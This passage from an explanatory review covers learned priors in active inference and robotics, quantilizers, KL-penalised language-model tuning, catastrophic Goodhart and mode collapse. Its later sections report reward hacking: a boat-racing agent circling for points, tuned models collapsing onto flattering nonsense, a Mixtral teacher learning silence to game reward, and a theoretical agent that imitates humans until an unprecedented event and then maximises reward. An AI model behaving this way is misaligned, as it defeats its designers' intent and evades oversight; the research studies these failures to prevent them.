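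A learner that copies demonstrations doesn't need a cost function, but the demonstrator may have used one. In one of Paraschos and colleagues' tests, movement primitives copied an optimal controller, so the prior they learned was ultimately derived from a cost function.

Shin and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agent learns from 5,000 pairs of successive observations how an expert's observations usually change, and uses this as its preference distribution. Unlike a preference for the goal alone, this distribution can lead a mountain car to back away from the goal first. The agent then turns the distribution back into a cost function by using the logarithm of each observation's preferred probability as a reward. It adds a term for information and learns to maximise the total by ordinary reinforcement learning.

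In their experiments, the learned preference worked better than a fixed preference for the goal, especially on the mountain car, where they report that the fixed preference led to little learning. However, their table and discussion number the conditions differently, so it is hard to be sure which result belongs to which condition. The learned preference also beat maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on two tasks. Without any practice, behavioural cloning did about as well as the learned preference on the mountain car and better at balancing a pole.

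A preference learned this way also mixes the expert's aims with the behaviour of the world. If gravity always slows the car on a slope, slowing down becomes a preferred observation, whether or not the expert wanted to slow down. Ziebart and colleagues' method can separate the two because it takes the set of possible trajectories as an input.

### Generative models of trajectories

Recent robotics research uses neural networks to learn much richer distributions over trajectories than a Gaussian. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* compares four types of model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it into a trajectory over many steps. Flow matching moves noise towards a trajectory along a learned flow. An autoregressive Transformer generates the trajectory piece by piece, and a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) decodes it from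 a short random code.

The task was to push a simulated ball uphill, around an obstacle and into a goal region. The board could be level from side to side or tilted 15 degrees either way, and the obstacle had three possible positions. A feedback controller provided 216 successful demonstrations. The researchers also restarted the simulator from points in these demonstrations and tried other actions, which gave 65,195 short examples of what happens after those actions. Without such examples, a model might learn what an expert does but not what would happen if the robot did something else.

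In the main test, each model knew the tilt. It generated a trajectory of six steps, the robot carried out the first action, and the model generated again. The researchers separately tested how well the models predicted the ball's position and how well they identified an unknown tilt from one observed movement:

| Model | Successes in 90 trials | Position error after six steps | Time per action | Tilt identified |
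|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 81 | 7.1 mm | 57 ms | 99% |
| CVAE | 49 | 8.7 mm | 6 ms | 99% |
| Flow matching | 43 | 14.4 mm | 200 ms | 99% |
| Autoregressive | 2 | 44.9 mm | 49 ms | 79% |

The CVAE predicted the ball almost as well as the diffusion model but succeeded far less often, so a good model of the world does not guarantee a good prior over actions, even when one network provides both. The prior also depends on correct beliefs, since giving the diffusion model the wrong tilt reduced its success rate by 80 percentage points.

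The models were less reliable outside their training data. In another test, the board tilted partway through recorded trials, and the models had to infer the new tilt without controlling the robot. The diffusion model typically became confident of the correct tilt after three observations, but by the 30th it was right in only 5 of 12 trials. By then the ball had slipped away from the pusher, and no demonstration showed how it would move. After further training on demonstrations of recovery from a tilt, the model needed only one observation and was still right in all 12 trials at the end.

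In the main test, the researchers left out the explicit task cost that their planner uses to choose among trajectories. The 81 successes therefore measure how well the diffusion model imitated its demonstrations, and the complete active inference controller remains untested.

A supplementary experiment combined learned trajectories with scoring. The planner generated several trajectories, used an accurate simulator to predict their results, and scored them for safety and progress. With about 44 milliseconds per decision, a planner using CVAE proposals succeeded in 16 of 18 familiar trials and all 18 trials with new starting points and goals. A standard search method given about the same time but no demonstrations failed every trial, although a much longer search closed most of the gap.

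Here the learned prior acts as a base distribution. It makes sensible trajectories likely enough for the planner to consider them, and the cost function selects among them. The demonstrations for this experiment came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, so a reward function had already shaped the prior.

### Learning from the agent's own experience

An agent can learn how the world works without a teacher, but this doesn't by itself give it a goal. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) simulated an agent loosely based on a bacterium searching for food. The agent could run forwards or tumble to face a random direction, and it sensed only whether it was facing towards or away from the food. It had to learn how running and tumbling changed what it sensed.

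The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: pursuing the goal, seeking information, doing both by minimising expected free energy, and acting at random. All the agents then minimised expected free energy in a test that started 400 units from the food.

Agents that sought both food and information needed the least experience to learn to reach the food, but their models of the world were less accurate than those of the information seekers and the random agents. They spent most of their time running towards food, so they learned a lot about that and little about anything else. When the researchers reversed the preference, the agents learned about running away from food.

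Of the agents that pursued only the goal, 36% still couldn't get even 50 units closer to the food after 4,000 steps of learning. Tschantz and colleagues call this a *bad bootstrap*. Suppose an agent facing the food starts out believing that it will still face the food 40% of the time after running and 50% after tumbling. It tumbles, finds that the 50% is about right, and tumbles again. It never runs, so it never discovers that running would nearly always keep it facing the food. A reward-seeking agent can get stuck in the same way.

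Tschantz and colleagues conclude that biased models can support good behaviour because of their inaccuracy, not just in spite of it. Their results support the weaker claim that an agent with limited experience benefits from learning about what matters for its goal, even though its model remains poor elsewhere. An agent that knew just as much about running towards food, and more about everything else, should do at least as well. It might do better if its goal changed, as Tschantz and colleagues accept.

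They also count the agent's preference as a useful misrepresentation, because the agent "expects" to face the food more often than the world alone would make likely. The researchers wrote in this expectation rather than having the agent learn it, and multiplied its effect by 1/10 to balance it against the value of information. They note that a wider preference distribution would have done the same. Either method sets a temperature, so the designer still decided both what the agent wanted and how much.

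The agent could learn its preferences too, but if it did so only by counting what it observed, it would come to prefer whatever is common, like the agent that switched from red to blue. Practice can produce a better prior if the agent remembers only its successful attempts, as in the method Russo studied. This requires a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded, and such a rule is a cost function with two values.

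### Inherited priors

Evolution is the best candidate for a source of priors that needs no designer or teacher. Friston and colleagues describe processes that adjust an organism's model at different speeds. Brain activity changes current beliefs, learning changes the connections between neurons, and development changes the brain's structure. Over generations, natural selection may favor some whole models over others, much as a statistician selects the model that best explains the data.

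Selection is mathematically close to inference. Suppose 1% of a population inherits a prior that makes them stay near water, and they leave 10% more offspring than the others. If the others' number of offspring is set to 1, each generation multiplies the group's share of the population by 1.1 and divides it by the population's average number of offspring. After about 48 generations, half the population has the prior. This update is Bayes' rule with the number of offspring in place of the likelihood. It is also the exponential formula, with the old shares as the base distribution and minus the logarithm of the number of offspring as the cost.

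So a biologist can describe selection with a cost function, but the organism doesn't need to contain or compute one, and nobody had to write one. Of the possible sources of the prior, evolution comes closest to what Friston and Clark want. But an evolutionary origin isn't a reason to prefer priors to costs, because an animal could just as well evolve a reward signal, such as pleasure in drinking, and learn how to get water.

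Friston and colleagues also try to derive some priors from a more basic principle. They assume that living things keep their states within a narrow range, and argue that an organism can do this only if it senses enough about the world. It should therefore expect to act in ways that reduce its uncertainty. They used this prior to simulate eye movements, in which the simulated agent looks wherever it expects to learn most. The derivation gives a reason to look around without mentioning reward, but it doesn't determine which states the organism should stay in. A camel and a penguin, for example, need different priors because they have to survive in different places.

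Inherited priors also reflect the environments of the organism's ancestors. A strong expectation of eating sweet food may have helped when such food was scarce, but can do harm when it is plentiful. Learning can correct some of this mismatch only if the prior can be revised, but a prior that serves as a goal has to resist revision to some extent.

An engineer can imitate evolution by generating many agents with different priors, keeping the best and varying them again. This can find priors that nobody would have thought of. In nature, survival and reproduction determine which agents are kept without anyone choosing a rule, but in a simulation the engineer has to write a fitness function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.

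## What a prior does to an agent that pushes a goal to extremes

A cost function rarely captures exactly what its designer wanted, and an agent that minimises it hard enough will exploit its errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples. An agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same boost because that scored more points than finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

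People rarely race boats in small circles, so a base distribution of human play would give that behaviour a low probability. An agent that has to stay close to the base can't easily go to such extremes. How much protection this gives depends on how the agent uses the base, how large the errors are, and where the base came from.

### Sampling from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, and samples from the top part in proportion to the base probabilities (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). To find the top part, the agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$.

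Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Dividing by $q$ makes the probabilities of the kept actions sum to 1, so $Q(a)$ is $D(a)/q$ for a kept action and 0 for a discarded one. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of $1/q$. If $h(a)$ is the harm an action does that the utility function leaves out, and $h(a)$ is never negative, then

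$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the base's. Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders would choose causes a market crash that costs other people \$100 million. The base's expected harm is then \$100 per plan, so the quantilizer's is at most \$10,000. If the plan that causes the crash is also the most profitable, a maximiser always chooses it, so the maximiser's expected harm is \$100 million. The designer needs to know only that humans rarely choose plans that cause crashes, not which plans those are.

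A quantilizer samples from the base conditioned on the action being in the top fraction $q$, so its KL divergence from the base is $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01. Maximising gives no such bound, even if the agent's score includes the prior. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, considers an agent that maximises utility plus a multiple of $\ln D(a)$. This agent still takes the same action every time, so an action with a base probability of one in a million can become a million times more likely.

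The best $q$ depends on how much harm the base does. Suppose the utilities of actions under the base follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The top fraction $q$ then has an average utility of $1 + \ln(1/q)$. If the base's expected harm is 0.01, the quantilizer's utility minus harm is at least $1 + \ln(1/q) - 0.01/q$:

| q | Average utility | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
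| 1 (imitation) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 1.00 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 7.91 | 10.00 | −2.09 |

### Where the bound fails

The bound requires $h(a)$ never to be negative, so actions can't have hidden benefits. Suppose half of human actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The base looks safe because its average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful half scores slightly higher on the utility function, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ takes only harmful actions. Carey proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

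Harm can also build up over several decisions. If an agent with $q = 0.01$ quantilizes three decisions separately, a harmful sequence can become 100³, or a million, times more likely than under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with problem size.

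Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards. The mountain car earned reward for being far to the right, though the real aim was to finish quickly. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though it was meant to stay up and move forward. The third game was pinball, in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from human play, and in all three games they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward.

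Quantilizers were less impressive when compared with plain imitation. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two games. The bound applied only in pinball. The agents had to learn the base and the top fraction from limited data, and the bound doesn't cover errors in that learning.

### Language models and the KL penalty

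When a language model writes an answer, the text is the trajectory and each word or piece of a word is an action. Training on a large collection of text gives the model a base distribution over answers. Developers then often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and tune the language model to score well on it. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$:

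$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r(x)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With reward in place of negative cost and $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, this is the minimisation problem that produced the exponential formula, so the best tuned model is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the KL penalty the same Bayesian interpretation as Todorov's muscle example, with the original model as the prior.

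Suppose a model can give a careful answer to a question, a brief one, or a flattering but nonsensical one that the reward model scores too highly.

| Answer | Reward | True value | Original model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1 |
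| Average true value | | | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 0 |

With a strong penalty, the answers improve slightly, because the model mostly moves from brief answers to careful ones. As the penalty weakens, the error in the reward increasingly determines the answers, and without a penalty the model produces only nonsense.

Correcting the reward so that nonsense scored 0 would not prevent collapse, because a model tuned without a penalty would then give the careful answer every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is still a failure because nobody wants a language model that can write only one text, even the best one. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which tuning for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

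They also point out that methods which minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the divergence leads to collapse. They conclude that the divergence explains why the penalised method succeeds, and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for tuning language models. They mention active inference as one alternative, because it treats the agent as a generative model. But their target distribution still contains $r(x)$, so someone still has to supply a reward.

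Some goals are easier to write as a distribution. If a model must never curse, the target can be the original model's distribution with every text containing a curse removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Generating texts from the original model and discarding the ones with curses produces exactly this distribution, without any tuning.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give this result if rewards under the original model are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average reward rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. However, real training need not follow this optimal path.

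### Very large reward errors

The exponential formula is sensitive to the size of an error in the reward, while a quantilizer uses only how the rewards rank the answers. In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ gives nonsense a probability of 0.1 whether its reward is 4 or 40. The tuned model with $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.09 if the reward is 4, but almost 1 if the reward is 40.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly this can go. Their result depends on whether the distribution of rewards is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose a model produces texts with rewards above $t$ with probability $10/t$, and otherwise behaves like the original. These texts add at least 10 to its average reward. If the original probability of such a text is $1/t^3$,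 which is heavy-tailed, or $e^{-t}$, which is not, the KL divergences are:

| t | How often the model produces such texts | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same reward with almost no penalty by producing more extreme texts less often. If the extreme rewards are errors, the true value of the model's output hardly changes, because the extreme texts are rare and the others are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The exponential formula gives no solution here, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, as it was for some paperclip goals.

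If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues proved that true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true values are also light-tailed and have no upper limit. They also scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for texts with extreme rewards but found none worth exploiting. A model that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of 13.35.

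Independence is harder to defend. In the three-answer example, the worst answer has the largest error, and true value falls even though no reward is extreme. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why too much tuning made answers worse in earlier experiments. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why tuning has worked so well.

A designer can limit the effect of large errors by replacing each reward with its rank. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an answer by the fraction of the original model's answers with a lower reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, only the top 23% of answers become more likely, and with $\beta = 0.01$ only the top 5%. Since these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $Z$ is about $\beta e^{1/\beta}$ for small $\beta$. The best answer's probability therefore rises the most, by a factor of about $1/\beta$, which is the quantilizer's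 bound with $\beta$ in place of $q$.

Neither ranks nor a penalty helps when the reward is wrong about something the base already does often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty rewards in a small example. With the first, which overrated rare, poor outputs, optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. With the second, whose largest error was on a common output, optimisation lowered the true reward from the start.

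### When the base is only a prediction

Developers want a tuned model to stay close to what trusted people would write, but in practice it stays close to a model that predicts what people would write, which may be much less safe. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictive model is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 0.01. An agent that copies the model exactly has a divergence of zero from it, and the people's divergence from the model is only about 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

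Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gap can allow an agent to pursue nearly maximal reward. Their base policy is an ideal predictor that considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and starts with more weight on shorter programs. One such program follows the human pattern until some unprecedented event, then maximises reward. Before that event, it predicts exactly as well as a program that always follows the human pattern, so no amount of data from that period can lower its weight relative to the other program's.

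If the extra instructions take 20 bits to write, the base gives this program at least $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the one it modifies. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward incurs a total penalty of at most $20\ln 2$, about 13.9, however long it continues afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

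An experiment with Mixtral tested whether a similar effect occurs in a real language model. The tuned model wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the original Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher's total divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used very little, because a predictor gives further empty lines a high probability after several have appeared.

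With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently, but another language model comparing transcripts still chose the original teacher over this one in 85% of cases. It chose the original in 89% of cases when the alternative was the teacher with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (about $e^{10}$) has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent although the average divergence per token was lower, so a small penalty per token is not evidence of normal behaviour. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the high reward for silence wasn't what made it simple.

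Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted people assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the base gives it 0, and an agent with a finite penalty can never take it. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks for help. If one of the models is correct, staying close to this base is at least as strict as staying close to the people themselves. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute it for a large language model.

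A learned base policy can also be too confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that when the base policy's variance shrank towards zero, the penalty became extremely large and training became unstable, even if the policy's average actions were good. As with the Gaussian priors for reaching, a smaller variance increases the penalty for the same departure.

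### Loss of diversity

Tuning for correct answers often makes a model's answers more alike. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that tuned models get better at solving problems on a single attempt, but often get worse when they have many attempts. If the original model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, it solves 81% of problems within 16 independent attempts. A tuned model that always gives the same answer to a given problem might solve half the problems on the first attempt, but it would still have solved only half after 16.

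Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the original model gives every answer some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the model can't collapse. But the optimum may give some answers only a tiny probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target distribution is often concentrated, so even perfect training would lose diversity.

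The reason is clear from the ratio between the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two correct answers have the same reward and one is a million times less likely than the other under the prior, it stays a million times less likely whatever the value of $\beta$. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the objective, and divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability.

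*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match a target distribution instead of maximising reward. The target is proportional to the exponential of the reward, multiplied by the original model's probabilities, which is the same kind of target that a KL penalty produces. The final version also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. If training fitted this objective perfectly, the division would make a difference in reward count a thousand times as much for answers of 1,000 tokens, and the method would be close to conditioning on a correct answer.

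On six sets of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% when trained with this method, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. Another language model judged the method's solutions to be nearly twice as diverse as those of the most diverse alternative. But on one set of problems, a smaller model scored 54.5% with this method and 64.5% with GRPO.

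*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that FlowRL still minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ is the tuned model and $P$ is the target, so the model can leave out some good answers. The paper approximates $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), however, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ can let a model learn a new task without disturbing what it already knows, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ can draw probability away from old abilities to cover the new target.

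### How far developers still use the penalty

Tuning on human preferences typically includes a KL penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Practice varies more when a model learns to reason from problems whose answers a program can check. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the penalty a key ingredient of this training, but *APO* (2025) notes that several recent studies removed it to improve performance. One reasonable argument for removing it is that a program that checks answers usually makes fewer errors than a model that predicts human preferences.

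*APO* tested this on a model that answers questions about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and reasoned better at most stages, but its performance later began to fall. With the penalty, it improved steadily and did better on general tests. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found a similar trade-off, in which the penalty preserved diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The penalty helped when the original model was fairly capable, but could prevent a weak one from learning.

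In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO changed the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model only slightly, from 53.4% to 54.0%. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without a penalty when rewards were rare. That penalty stabilised training by keeping the model close to its own recent behaviour, not to a trusted base.

A model can also stay close to its base without an explicit penalty if training stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that penalties often made little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. At the same distance from the base, models trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model but earned no more true reward. This may be why some developers can drop the penalty without much effect, but a longer training run could still take the model far from its base.
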